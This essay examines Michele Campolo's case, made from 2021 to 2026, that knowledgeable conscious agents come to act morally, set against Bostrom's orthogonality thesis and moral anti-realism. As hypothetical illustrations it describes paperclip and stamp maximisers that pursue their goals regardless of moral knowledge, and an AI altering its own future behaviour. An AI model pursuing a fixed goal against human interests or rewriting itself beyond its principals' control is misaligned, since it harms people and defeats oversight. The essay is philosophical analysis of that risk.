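# Michele Campolo's case against the orthogonality thesis and moral anti-realism

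## The two views Campolo opposes

Michele Campolo is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue aims that are good for people. His Effective Altruism Forum profile lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and four years of research at CEEALAR, a residential charity in Blackpool, England, for people with projects in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good). To explain what motivates his work, he asks readers to imagine having AI technology in the year 1500, when many people around them approve of witch hunts. How could they make an AI that can tell them the hunts are a terrible idea and convincingly explain why? An AI that learned only to repeat its makers' opinions would approve of the hunts too. Campolo wants one that could find the mistake by itself, and since 2021 he has argued that some agents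 would come to act morally just by learning and reasoning.

Campolo opposes two views common on the sites where he posts: the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong (a discussion site about reasoning and AI) and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum. One is the orthogonality thesis, roughly the claim that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. The other is moral anti-realism, the view that an AI could not discover moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or wants, because there are none. Many people hold both views, but someone can accept either without the other.

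### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, and in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he wrote: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." More or less any degree of intelligence, he added, "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples are an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi forever, and one that maximises the number of paperclips.

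The "more or less" in the orthogonality thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

A lot depends on the definition of intelligence. Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and on that definition the case for the thesis is strong. Think about what a paperclip maximiser does. For each policy π open to it, it estimates how many paperclips would result, and it follows the policy with the highest estimate:

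π* = argmax over π of E[number of paperclips | π]

More intelligence improves the estimates and widens the search over policies, but it doesn't change the quantity inside the brackets. The same machinery would run just as well with human welfare there. If you told this machine that it was wasting the universe, it could agree with every factual premise you offered and still find no error by its own standards.

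Bostrom notes that David Hume's theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis. Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, so the beliefs that come with high intelligence couldn't create a new goal by themselves. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, another defence of the thesis, draws the same comparison with Hume. But Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, he argues, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Someone might also build an optimiser so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

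Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain that falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be a brilliant planner either way. He even allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. This, he writes, "need not undermine the orthogonality thesis", since an agent could be flawless at means-ends reasoning and still lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires.

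That caveat makes the thesis very hard to refute, but it also limits what the thesis can rule out. Even if moral facts motivated everyone who grasped them, the thesis would survive because of agents that can't grasp them. It would imply nothing about the agents Campolo cares about, which are those able to grasp moral facts.

### Existence, difficulty and likelihood

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of LessWrong and an early writer on AI risk, gives a more detailed version in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a reference site he largely wrote. He distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any level of intelligence and any goal that an agent could work out how to achieve, at least one possible agent with that level of intelligence pursues that goal. It doesn't cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even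 and odd, and it doesn't require that every agent design can take on every goal.

The strong form adds that a goal creates no difficulty for an agent beyond the difficulty of achieving it. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers us enormous wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble thinking of ways to make a lot of them. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at this as we would be if somebody paid us. This could turn out to be false if, for example, an agent could stay devoted to paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are, and the blind spot made it a worse planner. Yudkowsky accepts that such a discovery would count against him.

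He gives several reasons to expect no such discovery. The space of possible minds is so big that any claim about all of them has a huge number of chances to fail, although he admits that this applies to any mental property. His argument from self-modification is better. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and thinks them bad. A paperclip maximiser would likewise have reason to refuse a change that made it kind, since it would then make fewer paperclips. Researchers have also formally specified agents that have unrealistic amounts of computing power and can be given any utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). Anyone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing sentient life has to explain why only the benevolent versions could run efficiently on real hardware. This is a fair challenge to a claim about *all* AIs but a weaker one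 to a claim about some, because these specifications start from agents with a fixed utility function.

You can't tell from either form which goals an actual training process will produce. A goal can be possible for an intelligent agent, and no harder to have than any other, even if training never produces it. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people worried about AI of defending the theoretical possibility and then writing as if we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation.

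For example, Yudkowsky's page uses the thesis to support the warning that if you fail to build a nice AI, it "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". The existence claim is enough if "not automatically" means that nobody can guarantee the AI will be nice, but if it means that the AI probably won't be, he needs evidence about how people build AIs.

### Why Yudkowsky gave up the opposite view

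Yudkowsky once held a view close to the one he now rejects. In a mailing-list exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that if something really is the moral thing to do, superintelligences will be "bound by the same reasoning". He wanted programmers to make an AI seek correct answers rather than give it a particular set of values, which they might get wrong. His example was an AI that has a rigid definition of "human", keeps people alive for trillions of years and forbids them even to relieve their boredom. Campolo's witch-hunt problem comes from a similar worry. Bostrom's replies already contained the core of his later thesis. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and said that a sufficiently intelligent being might well recognise good and bad, but that whether it would feel moved to act on that is a separate question.

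Ten years later Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his mistake. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls that his ethics seemed to him a product of his intelligence, so he thought superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs his argument from 1997. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome has a utility of zero, and that possibility cancels out of any expected-utility calculation. So we can act as if life has a meaning, and build a superintelligence to find out what it is. Campolo uses a similar argument. The older Yudkowsky finds many flaws in it. The most relevant here is that he had assumed, without noticing, that "should" is inherently compelling, so that any mind that derived a "should" would have to obey it.

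According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the story gave him a third case, a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. He generalised from the three to the idea of an optimisation process, which restricts the future to a small range of the possible outcomes. A model linking actions to outcomes, plus a utility function over the outcomes, would steer the future towards whatever the function ranked highest. He then saw that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

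This works against the idea that any superintelligence must be moral, since one counterexample is enough. It is less clear how much it shows about minds in general. Roko, a commenter, objected under the essay that his own mind wasn't this kind of optimisation process, and Yudkowsky replied that he didn't regard humans as expected-utility maximisers either.

### What anti-realists on the forums believe

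Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realists deny this. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to describe facts but never do, because no such facts exist. Non-cognitivists think that "murder is wrong" is closer to "boo, murder!" and is neither true nor false. Subjectivists think that moral claims can be true, but only relative to somebody's attitudes or culture. Naturalism, as Campolo used the word in 2021, is the claim that we can know right and wrong by observing the physical world, as we know scientific facts. A realist can reject naturalism and hold that moral facts are of a separate kind that we can't discover through science.

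A commenter on Campolo's 2021 post about naturalism summarised the alternative view, which the commenter thought most people on the forum held. On this view, different agents pursue different goals. They also make up norms to get along, much like laws or etiquette, and some principles, such as fairness and resistance to bullying, are just good strategies for an agent that has to live among others. The universe probably contains no ultimate moral rules, and if it did, they wouldn't matter. "Morality" is an ambiguous label for some mixture of these things, and different people probably mean different things by it. The commenter concluded that it's better to talk about giving AI the same goals as us than about making AI moral.

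This position is attractive because it accounts for a lot of moral behaviour without needing any facts beyond goals, norms and strategy. But the remark that ultimate rules "wouldn't matter" is a separate claim, that agents could ignore moral facts. A realist could agree with that, so it isn't a reason to think that moral facts don't exist.

Yudkowsky doesn't fit the anti-realist label very well. In his theory, described on the Arbital page *Normative extrapolated volition*, "right" refers to the output of a very complicated logical function. The function comes from extrapolating a person's present way of making decisions to what they would decide if they knew more, had time to consider more arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. The output is a fact that people can be wrong about, and it doesn't change when their desires do. For example, a pill that made you want to kill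 people wouldn't make killing right. The page therefore classifies the theory as a form of moral realism, related to the academic work of Peter Railton and Frank Jackson.

Still, the speaker's actual mind determines which function "right" refers to. By a strict test of mind-independence, this looks like anti-realism. Yudkowsky also reaches the same conclusion as the commenter about what an AI will do. A paperclip maximiser doesn't disagree with us about what is right, because it never computes that function.

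The same ambiguity makes the surveys hard to interpret. The table compares a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and people from related communities with PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020. The 2016 figures exclude respondents who chose no option, and the philosophers in the 2020 survey could endorse more than one answer.

| Position | LessWrong survey, 2016 | Philosophers, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
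| Realism about mind-independent moral facts | 17.7% | 31.6% naturalist, 26.6% non-naturalist |
| Constructivism (truth depends on what agents would accept after rational deliberation) | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Subjectivism | 28.2% | not an option |
| Non-cognitivism or expressivism | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Error theory | 5.1% | 5.3% |

About 82% of the LessWrong respondents were anti-realists if realism requires mind-independent facts, but about 85% were realists if it only requires that some moral claims are true. So Campolo is right that his kind of realism is a minority view there, or at least it was in 2016, but few of these people thought that all moral talk is false or meaningless. In a more recent and much rougher survey, *Informal Poll on Moral Realism Among EAs at EAG Bay Area*, Birnbaum (2025) asked around 50 people at an effective altruism conference and found about two anti-realists for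 every realist. Among philosophers, by contrast, 62% leaned towards realism and 26% towards anti-realism when PhilPeople asked simply about the two views.

### Knowing what is right and not caring

Whether a realist should worry about the orthogonality thesis depends on how moral beliefs relate to motivation. Moral internalism is the view that recognising a moral truth by itself gives you some motivation to act on it. Externalists deny this. Suppose it is a fact, whatever anyone wants, that torture is wrong. A paperclip maximiser reads all of moral philosophy and comes to believe this fact, in the same way that it believes Kilimanjaro is a mountain. Torture doesn't affect the number of paperclips, so the belief affects what the machine does only when it needs to predict or placate humans. An externalist finds no contradiction in this story, and can be a realist and accept even the strong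 form of the thesis.

The thesis does conflict with what Yudkowsky calls "universalist moral internalism", the view that whatever is right must, by definition, motivate every mind that understands it. He knows of nobody familiar with the advanced arguments for orthogonality who still defends this view. In the 2020 survey, 41% of philosophers favored internalism about moral motivation and 39% favored externalism, but those figures don't measure support for the universalist version. As Yudkowsky understands it, modern philosophers usually use "internalism" for a milder claim about the speaker: if I call something right, part of what I mean is that it motivates me. Campolo was happy to reject the universalist version in 2021, but his 2025 claim that any conscious agent with enough knowledge acts morally is much closer to it.

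## Campolo's argument that knowledge leads agents to act morally

In 2021 Campolo claimed only that someone could build an AI that works out what matters and then acts on it. By 2025 he was making a claim about every conscious agent. That claim needs much more support, and in 2026 he tried two further arguments for it.

### Scientist AI

Campolo posted *Naturalism and AI alignment* in April 2021. He worried that disputes about whether morality is subjective might never end, because neither side predicts any observation that would surprise the other. He thought AI could provide such observations. His experiment uses Scientist AI, an artificial researcher that applies the scientific method to build accurate models of the world, perhaps without emotions or the usual human biases. It would study a world that contains conscious beings, or a good simulation of one, and researchers would then examine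 its knowledge base. Finding a statement like "pain is bad" would be evidence for naturalism. If they found no moral statements, or at most a summary of human preferences, naturalism would lose credibility. If people disputed the result, researchers could change the design slightly and run the experiment again.

An AI's conclusion that "pain is bad" would be interesting only if the AI had reached it from its own observations, and if it went beyond describing what creatures want and avoid. An AI that had read human books could have copied the claim, and an anti-realist already accepts that animals avoid pain. Even if the conclusion met both conditions, the AI might record it and continue its chemistry work without changing anything it did.

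Campolo described a second agent, which starts with a drive for knowledge and, as it learns, changes its behaviour to fit what it concludes is important. He compares this to growing up, where innate drives determine most of what a baby does, but adults do some things because they believe them to be important. He says the hard part is defining "act according to what you believe is important" without building in any particular values. In a comment, he suggested dividing the job among three parts. One keeps expanding the knowledge base, another searches it for anything of value, and the last decides what to do given the results so far. The agent wouldn't need much power. You could let it control only its messages in a chat window and see what it writes.

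Campolo expects such an agent to know about pain because accurate beliefs are useful to an agent with many different tasks. Believing that Tokyo is in China won't hurt you on a trip from Paris to Berlin, but it might if you're planning a holiday around the world.

In November 2021 Campolo followed this with *From language to ethics by automated reasoning*, where he conjectured that an AI with enough knowledge of the world, expressed in ordinary language, could come to act ethically just by reasoning, without needing empathy, social drives or even experiences. But if many such AIs, with different designs and different starting knowledge, all concluded that nothing is valuable, he thought we should accept that morality is a human-centred idea after all.

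### What the 2025 claim means

Campolo made the bigger claim in August 2025, in *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*. His more exact version is roughly this:

For every conscious agent A, there is some knowledge K such that, if A has K, A acts morally.

K can be different for different agents, and A may never get it. A dog can't acquire the knowledge that would make it moral, so a badly behaved dog isn't a counterexample. Campolo means the claim in the title, which is slightly stronger than the formula. If one lesson made an agent moral and the next undid the effect, the formula would still be true, but people wouldn't describe this as acting morally "with enough knowledge".

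Campolo's argument depends heavily on his definitions. He defines a conscious agent as one that has experiences, can roughly distinguish what it does from what happens to it, and lets its knowledge affect its actions. The argument also assumes that the agent's experiences have valence, meaning that they can feel good or bad. He defines knowledge as whatever results from experience and from reasoning about experience. This includes knowing what agony is like, which an agent that had only read about agony would not know.

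In Campolo's account, acting morally has two parts. The first is behaving in a way that takes other conscious beings' experiences into account, favours good experiences over bad ones, and is relatively impartial about whose they are. Campolo doesn't want this to be demanding, and it mostly rules out things that almost everyone would recognise as very bad, such as killing lots of people for fun.

The other part is that the behaviour has to come from the agent's own reasoning about what is important. Lucky, a robot that acts at random and happens never to have hurt anyone, doesn't qualify. Neither does Alice, a four-year-old who behaves well because she can't bear to upset her strict parents. Peter qualifies because he takes a course on ethics, forms his own view of what matters, and becomes a lifeguard who specialises in saving children from shallow ponds. An AI that behaves well only because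 its makers gave it moral directives (explicit instructions or trained rules about what is good or bad) fails for the same reason as Alice.

### From reward to rational action

Campolo describes how an agent learns. It starts with something like reflexes, which valence alters so that the agent repeats what felt good and looks for ways out of what felt bad. Correct beliefs usually help with this, so reward also reinforces reliable ways of finding things out. Campolo's example is a caveman called Argh, who wants to know which of two stones would make the better tool. He throws both at the cave wall and keeps the one that holds up. If he notices over the years that this test usually gives the right answer, he has learned something about his own methods.

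For Campolo, an agent acts rationally if it distinguishes reliable from unreliable ways of acquiring knowledge and, when it reliably learns that action X is better than action Y in some context or for some task, does X. Argh would be irrational if he ran the test and then absent-mindedly kept the weaker stone.

Campolo gives a proper argument for this part, and most of it is convincing. He admits an exception for an agent rewarded specifically for false beliefs, but such an agent would be odd to build. The word "better" needs more care. Reward explains why Argh would learn to act on the conclusion that one stone is better *for making a tool*, but it doesn't yet explain why he would act on the conclusion that something is better apart from any task. Perhaps the habit would carry over, but that is a further step in the argument.

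### The two buttons

Next, the agent notices patterns in its own experience. Extreme valence draws its attention, leaves memories, and seems worth acting on. If the agent learns that it could feel much worse than it ever has, it will try to prevent that, even though it feels no pain now.

Campolo asks the reader to imagine a button. You know that you will soon suffer a lot unless you push it. You can take as long as you like to decide, you feel no fear in the meantime, and you know you would never later think the suffering had been worth it. Presumably you push. In a second version, the suffering will fall on a stranger, who could be anyone. Your choice won't affect you at all. You won't feel guilt, distress or sadistic pleasure, and nobody will punish you after you die. Campolo asks whether you would still push the button.

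Campolo hopes that you push both times. Nobody was in pain yet in either case, so you decided by reasoning that pushing was better, not by reacting to pain. The two decisions seem to come from the same kind of reasoning. He takes this to suggest that a rational agent sees extreme valence as important no matter who experiences it. A machine could reason the same way if it knew what suffering is like and understood that others can suffer.

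Campolo says that the thought experiment doesn't prove anything, and his step-by-step summary labels this step "suggested by thought experiment". The conditions remove everything you might feel afterwards, but they don't remove the concern for other people that you had before you saw the button. If you got that concern from evolution and your upbringing, it could explain why you push the second time. Someone without that concern might reason just as carefully and not push the button.

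In a comment, Campolo gives an example that is harder to explain in this way. Some people worry about the suffering of wild snakes and insects, although humans instinctively find these animals repulsive. He thinks that if you lost your empathy, you would find it harder to care about them but wouldn't stop completely, because the concern also depends on your ability to reason and generalise. This is some evidence that reasoning can extend concern to new creatures, even against a gut reaction, but the people in the example already cared about somebody.

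The agent also has to conclude that valence matters *more* than other things. Campolo thinks this is partly self-evident from everyday experience, and he also argues against the alternatives. One alternative is that extremely rational agents might care about something else entirely, such as piling up grains of sand. Human intelligence is fairly general, so if that were the rational view, he would expect some philosopher to have found it and argued for it convincingly. Most traditions, including religions, treat suffering as bad, and the threat of divine punishment would make no sense otherwise. He allows that things we don't know about, perhaps kinds of experience that no human can have, might matter even more than our suffering and happiness. An agent might instead conclude that nothing matters. Campolo responds with a wager argument that an agent who isn't certain of this loses nothing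 by acting as if something does matter.

Campolo then considers agents whose different biases permanently lead them to different values. He finds it implausible that their values would stay just as far apart if each agent knew everything the others had experienced and how its own biases had shaped what it cares about. An agent that understood itself this well could also swap its biases for another agent's, so it would need a reason to keep its own. If it thinks its own are better, it accepts that some biases are better than others, and if it doesn't, the wager applies again. The argument is clever, but it assumes that an agent needs a neutral reason to prefer its own values. Gandhi, in Yudkowsky's example, thinks murder is bad, so he refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people. He doesn't need a neutral reason to prefer his values to a murderer's, and it isn't obvious that other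 agents would need one.

Campolo presents his argument as inductive rather than as a proof. He compares his inferences to seeing ten white swans in a park and expecting the next one to be white. If that argument fails, he has a weaker claim, that only *some* conscious agents, including at least some humans, act morally once they know enough. This is nearly as useful to anyone who wants to build a moral AI, since they could try to build an agent of that kind. He says it would count against his view if people built many different AIs and none ever acted morally without moral directives.

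### Singer and Totschnig

Campolo cites two philosophers who had said similar things. Peter Singer, in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), considers the idea that beings with highly developed reasoning are better able to be impartial. If there is anything in it, he writes, we have some reason to believe that superintelligent beings will do "the most good they possibly can", without any special effort from us. Campolo's claim covers every conscious agent, not only superintelligent ones, but the behavior it predicts is little more than common decency. In Campolo's argument, intelligence matters mainly because a faster reasoner learns more.

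In *The problem of superintelligence* (2019), Wolfhart Totschnig rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He is confident that a superintelligence would settle on a goal that seems sensible to it, given how it sees the world and its place in it, but he doesn't think this guarantees a moral goal. If there are objective facts about what anyone should do, he expects a superintelligence to discover them and set its goals accordingly. If our values come from our evolution, its values will come from its own and could be very different from ours. And if all value is arbitrary, it might pick a goal at random or do nothing at all. So you can reject the orthogonality thesis and still expect an AI with terrible goals. Campolo's wager is in effect an argument that an agent unsure which of these possibilities is true would act as if there were objective facts about what it should do.

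### Trying on other minds

Campolo's *From nothing to important actions* (April 2026) rebuilds the argument from statements that are very hard to deny, such as that some visual experiences look darker than others and that some experiences feel better than others. Someone who saw every colour as equally bright might deny the first, so Campolo imagines a "consciousness device" that lets you have another being's experiences for a while and then returns you to your own. After a few minutes as somebody who sees greys, this person would remember the difference and stop objecting. The device would likewise persuade a being whose own experiences all felt neutral that some experiences feel better than others.

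Statements about action are harder. Feeling terrible usually makes an agent do something about it, but a monk with enough self-control might feel exactly what you feel and not flinch. The device can't settle this one, because the monk differs from you in how he reacts. People also act on what seems important to them, whatever they are feeling. A student who is enjoying a party can decide to drop out of university to avoid the next round of exams. Campolo thinks that this kind of action requires three things of an agent:

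- Its model of the world is complex enough to include the things it might find important. You can't care about strangers without some idea that other minds exist.
- It reasons about what to do, and this reasoning can affect its actions on any topic. An AI would fail this condition if only its reasoning about paperclips could ever reach its actions, even if some part of it concluded that other things mattered more.
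- It isn't completely unmoved by its own conclusions about what is important.

The second condition, which amounts to unrestricted reasoning, is the one that matters most to him.

Campolo then supposes that such an agent has unlimited use of the device. Among the minds it experiences are religious people who follow conflicting commands on poor evidence, and philosophers who think that nothing matters, to whom the wager applies. Another philosopher thinks that suffering matters because of how it feels, and this view seems coherent and starts from something evident. After living as many different people, the agent can't easily attribute its conclusion to its own upbringing. Even a selfish agent plans for its future self, who is also somewhat distant from it, so doing things for others can't seem completely alien. Campolo's best guess is that the agent will act to reduce suffering and improve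 wellbeing, at least to some extent.

The device is a good way to establish what experiences are like, but it helps less with the last step. The agent also becomes the egoist, who thinks that only his own experiences give him reasons because they are the only ones he has directly. Campolo guesses, with little further support, that an agent whose reasoning had no special restrictions would find concern for everyone more sensible than the egoist's view.

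Campolo then argues that the agent may not need to be conscious. An unconscious AI that is extremely good at science and engineering could build a second AI, conscious and trustworthy, that reports its experiences in a language the first one understands. From these reports, the first AI could check that feeling good feels better than feeling bad without feeling anything itself. The third condition also becomes easier to meet, because an AI may be able to change itself. If it acts on its conclusions only occasionally, it could use one of those times to make itself act on them more often. Any large model trained on human text already has concepts of morals, gods and other minds. The remaining condition is the second, that an AI's reasoning about what matters can affect its actions without restriction. Campolo predicts that an AI that meets it will eventually act to reduce suffering.

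This fits awkwardly with the 2025 argument, in which the agent knew what suffering was like because it had suffered, and suffering seemed important to it largely for that reason. Even a trustworthy report that pain feels bad provides a different sort of knowledge. It resembles the knowledge of the well-read paperclip maximiser, which believes that torture is wrong and carries on making paperclips. In 2025 Campolo left open whether a mind must feel anything to prefer a happy world to a depressed one. With the second AI, he explains how an unconscious machine could learn the facts about experience, but not why it would care about them.

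### How a wanton becomes a moral agent

Campolo wrote most of *From wantons to moral agents* at AFFINE, a seminar on superintelligence alignment near Prague scheduled for 28 April to 28 May 2026, so the post is from about the middle of that year. He takes the word "wanton" from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A wanton has desires but no preference about which of them moves it to act. A smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants not to be moved by that desire is therefore not a wanton. Frankfurt thought that very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires are wantons.

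To explain how a wanton could turn into something else, Campolo describes each force on it, such as hunger, habit or emotion, as a vector with one number for each available action. Each number measures how strongly the force pushes towards that action. The wanton adds up the vectors and takes the action with the largest total. One of the forces is what seems worth doing, and reasoning affects this force.

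For example, suppose a tired and hungry wanton has some food and an injured companion. With some made-up numbers:

| Force | Eat the food | Share it | Sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Tiredness | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| What seems worth doing | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The wanton eats. Doubling the last force would raise its contributions to 2, 10 and 2 and the totals to 9, 11 and 5, so the wanton would share. More generally, if you multiply that force by w, eating scores 7 + w and sharing scores 1 + 5w, so sharing wins when w is greater than 1.5.

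Campolo says that general reasoning is the main force moving an agent if removing it would change the action and removing any other force would not. In the table, hunger is the force whose removal would change the action. Without it, the totals would be 2, 5 and 4, and the wanton would share. After the doubling, only removing reasoning would change the action.

After dinner, a wanton might strengthen a force that hunger keeps outweighing. Suppose its hunger is now zero, habit pushes with strength 2 towards carrying on as before, and what seems worth doing pushes with strength 3 towards changing. The wanton changes itself, and the next time it is hungry, it shares.

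This works only if changing itself seems worth doing to the wanton. Campolo starts with reasoning as an ordinary skill, like that of a hungry animal in a maze that remembers which paths it has tried and stops for water on the way to the food. A wanton with complex enough cognition can apply the same skill to itself. It notices that various forces move it, and asks whether it could be wrong about what seems worth doing. To answer, it uses habits of thought learned elsewhere, such as noticing uncertainty and thinking for longer when that would help. Campolo expects it to conclude that following reliable ways of working out what is most worth doing is better than being moved by hunger or bad reasoning. It might also reach this conclusion by suspecting that extreme suffering is bad in itself, which makes it worth finding out reliably what else is bad in itself. Either way, it now has a preference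 about what moves it, so it is no longer a wanton.

None of this explains why the agent's reasoning would favour less suffering. Campolo assumes that agents of this kind, once they know enough, agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing. He cites his earlier posts and some experimental evidence as support. The 5 under "Share it" in the table represents this assumption. Swapping it with the 1 under "Sleep" and doubling the force as before gives an agent whose reasoning leads it to sleep while its companion goes hungry.

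Campolo replies that his account needs to be only approximately right for the purpose of building an AI that doesn't do bad things. If an AI's attention didn't stay on the right questions, its designers could redirect it. An AI that learns from human data will also pick up human biases, which make it more likely to conclude that less suffering is better. This would help the designers but make it harder for them to tell whether that conclusion came from the AI's reasoning or from the data.

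## Can reasoning alone change what an agent aims for?

Most of Campolo's critics accept that an AI could learn a lot about morality, but doubt that this would change what it wants. In 2021 Campolo could answer that he was describing only one possible agent. That answer is no longer enough, because since 2025 he has made a claim about every conscious agent.

### What about psychopaths?

A reader of the 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum called its central idea "dangerously wrong". An AI might come to know everything about human morality, either because naturalism is true or because it has read our books, but the reader saw nothing to stop it from ignoring that knowledge and acting in its own interest, as many humans do. The reader added that moral realists might reject the orthogonality thesis, but asked, "what about psychopaths?"

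A psychopath who can explain why people think cruelty is wrong, and is cruel anyway, looks like a counterexample to the idea that moral knowledge is enough to change an agent's aims. A realist could answer that the psychopath has only learned what other people think. Campolo replied that he had claimed only that one agent whose aims moral knowledge would change could exist, so he didn't need to settle the question about psychopaths. He hadn't spent much time on the research on them and thought the evidence was hard to interpret. He thought the agent he described probably belonged to a larger class, but his description was too sketchy for him to guess how large, so he offered no guarantee about all agents of any kind.

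Campolo gave a similar answer on LessWrong after reading Yudkowsky's Arbital page, which claims only that at least one possible agent has a given goal. He wrote that "statements like 'All agents do X' cannot be exact" and pointed out that his own claim had the same form as the page's, so both could be true.

As evidence that such an agent could exist, Campolo pointed to philosophers who are convinced that caring about conscious experience is the rational thing to do. He argued that an algorithm that worked like one of their minds would already be somewhat aligned and would probably stay that way after more reflection. A commenter agreed that early AI systems would do philosophy, but expected them to get it wrong. In the commenter's view, every moral theory so far is too vague, depends on the speaker's intuitions, or, like classical utilitarianism, would lead an AI in control of the world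 to do something like killing everyone. So even an AI that reasons its way to new aims and sincerely acts on them could be very dangerous.

### From one agent to every conscious agent

By August 2025 Campolo was himself making a claim about "all agents". He still called it approximate and allowed that forms of consciousness wildly different from ours might be exceptions. But he added that if they were too different, we might not call them conscious agents, and then the claim would still seem true. This qualification makes the claim easier to defend but less informative.

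It helps to write the versions out. Let M(A, K) mean that agent A acts morally when its knowledge is K.

- In 2021: there is some A and some K such that M(A, K).
- In 2025, as he states it exactly: for every conscious A, there is some K such that M(A, K).
- In 2025, as the title suggests: for every conscious A, there is some K such that M(A, K′) for every K′ that includes K.

The exact 2025 statement is weaker than it looks, because it's compatible with the claim that, for every conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would make it selfish. Both would be true of an agent that always followed the last book it read. The statement is also very hard to refute by observation, because a critic would need to find an agent that no knowledge could make moral.

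The version in the title does rule out a selfish rival of the same form. Suppose that knowledge K makes an agent A moral whatever else it learns, and knowledge L makes A selfish whatever else it learns. If A knew both, it would have to be both moral and selfish, which is impossible. So this is the version that would tell us something about what very knowledgeable agents end up aiming for. But it doesn't imply that any agent will acquire the knowledge before causing a disaster. Campolo expects that an agent whose early rewards came from selfish actions might need more time, more experience or outside guidance.

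### Stamps and paperclips

A commenter on the 2025 post described a stamp collector, a machine that exchanges data with the internet and can perfectly predict the results of its actions. For every series of messages it could send, it works out how many stamps it would end up with, and it sends the series that would get it the most. It may know that stamps have no moral importance, but this doesn't affect its choice, because it picks messages by counting stamps.

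Campolo replied that the commenter had left out consciousness, the main premise of his argument. He accepted that a giant neural network optimised to produce stamps seems possible. He wasn't sure you could describe such a machine as thinking anything important, since it would produce stamps whatever it thought. He said that if consciousness made no difference, he would have argued that *any* AI with enough knowledge acts morally, which he thinks is false.

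This is a large concession, because people who worry about powerful optimisers worry about what the machines would do, whether or not the machines feel anything.

Suppose the stamp collector is conscious. Campolo says that with enough knowledge it would start to act rationally, wonder whether anything is worth doing, and end up acting morally. But giving the machine experiences doesn't change how it picks its outputs. It would still send whichever sequence led to the most stamps, even if some part of it had concluded that suffering was more important. Campolo himself remarked that a conscious stamp collector might never report being conscious, because it would say so only if saying so maximised stamps. Likewise, it would act on a moral conclusion only if doing so maximised stamps.

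This machine also seems to fit his definition of a conscious agent. It has experiences, it could distinguish its own actions from other events, and its knowledge affects its actions, since it changes its plans when it learns a better way to get stamps. So if such a machine is possible, either the claim about every conscious agent is false, or the definition needs another condition about *how* knowledge affects action. Campolo told the commenter that if he was wrong, the most likely mistake was in how he had separated conscious agents from everything else. I think this exchange supports that guess.

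The appendix to the 2025 post discusses a conscious paperclip maximiser called Clipponscious. According to Campolo, it must lack at least one of three things:

- enough knowledge about valence, conscious experience, other minds or how the world works
- the knowledge that it could be wrong about paperclips being the most important thing, or of how to reason from evidence
- the knowledge of how to change its own future behaviour so that it stops making paperclips

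If it had all three, he says, it would eventually stop, even if it really liked paperclips.

The list omits a Clipponscious that knows all of this and keeps pursuing paperclips. It can be wrong about the importance of paperclips only if it has a belief about their importance, and it might just have a procedure that ranks actions by the number of paperclips. Knowing how to stop also doesn't give it a reason to stop, just as knowing how to burn down their own houses doesn't give people a reason to do it.

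In an older LessWrong discussion of paperclip maximisers, one commenter thought that a machine that discovered agony would have to change its goals, and that anyone not profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. Others replied that the machine would have no reason to spend effort on agony, and that it could fully emulate a creature that feels pain without having pleasure or pain of its own. If "understanding" agony includes being disturbed by it, then understanding it does motivate an agent, but a machine could know every other fact about agony and still make paperclips.

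### A week of other people's suffering

In his 2025 post, Campolo returns to antisocial people and says we can't conclude much from their behaviour, because none of them has anywhere near the knowledge that a conscious agent could have in theory. He asks readers to imagine the most immoral person they have heard of spending a week living through the worst conscious states that humans have ever experienced, one after the other, and to consider whether that person would still act immorally afterwards.

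A week like that could change someone in many ways. It could leave them terrified of anything connected with suffering, or too damaged to do much at all. Campolo defines knowledge so broadly that almost any lasting effect of the week could count. By that definition, someone who tries heroin and then craves it has also gained knowledge, although most people would say that the drug changed what that person wants. Campolo's definition of acting morally partly addresses this, since it requires good behaviour to come from the person's own reasoning about what is important, and fear alone wouldn't qualify. But we can't tell from the thought experiment whether reasoning or fear would cause the change.

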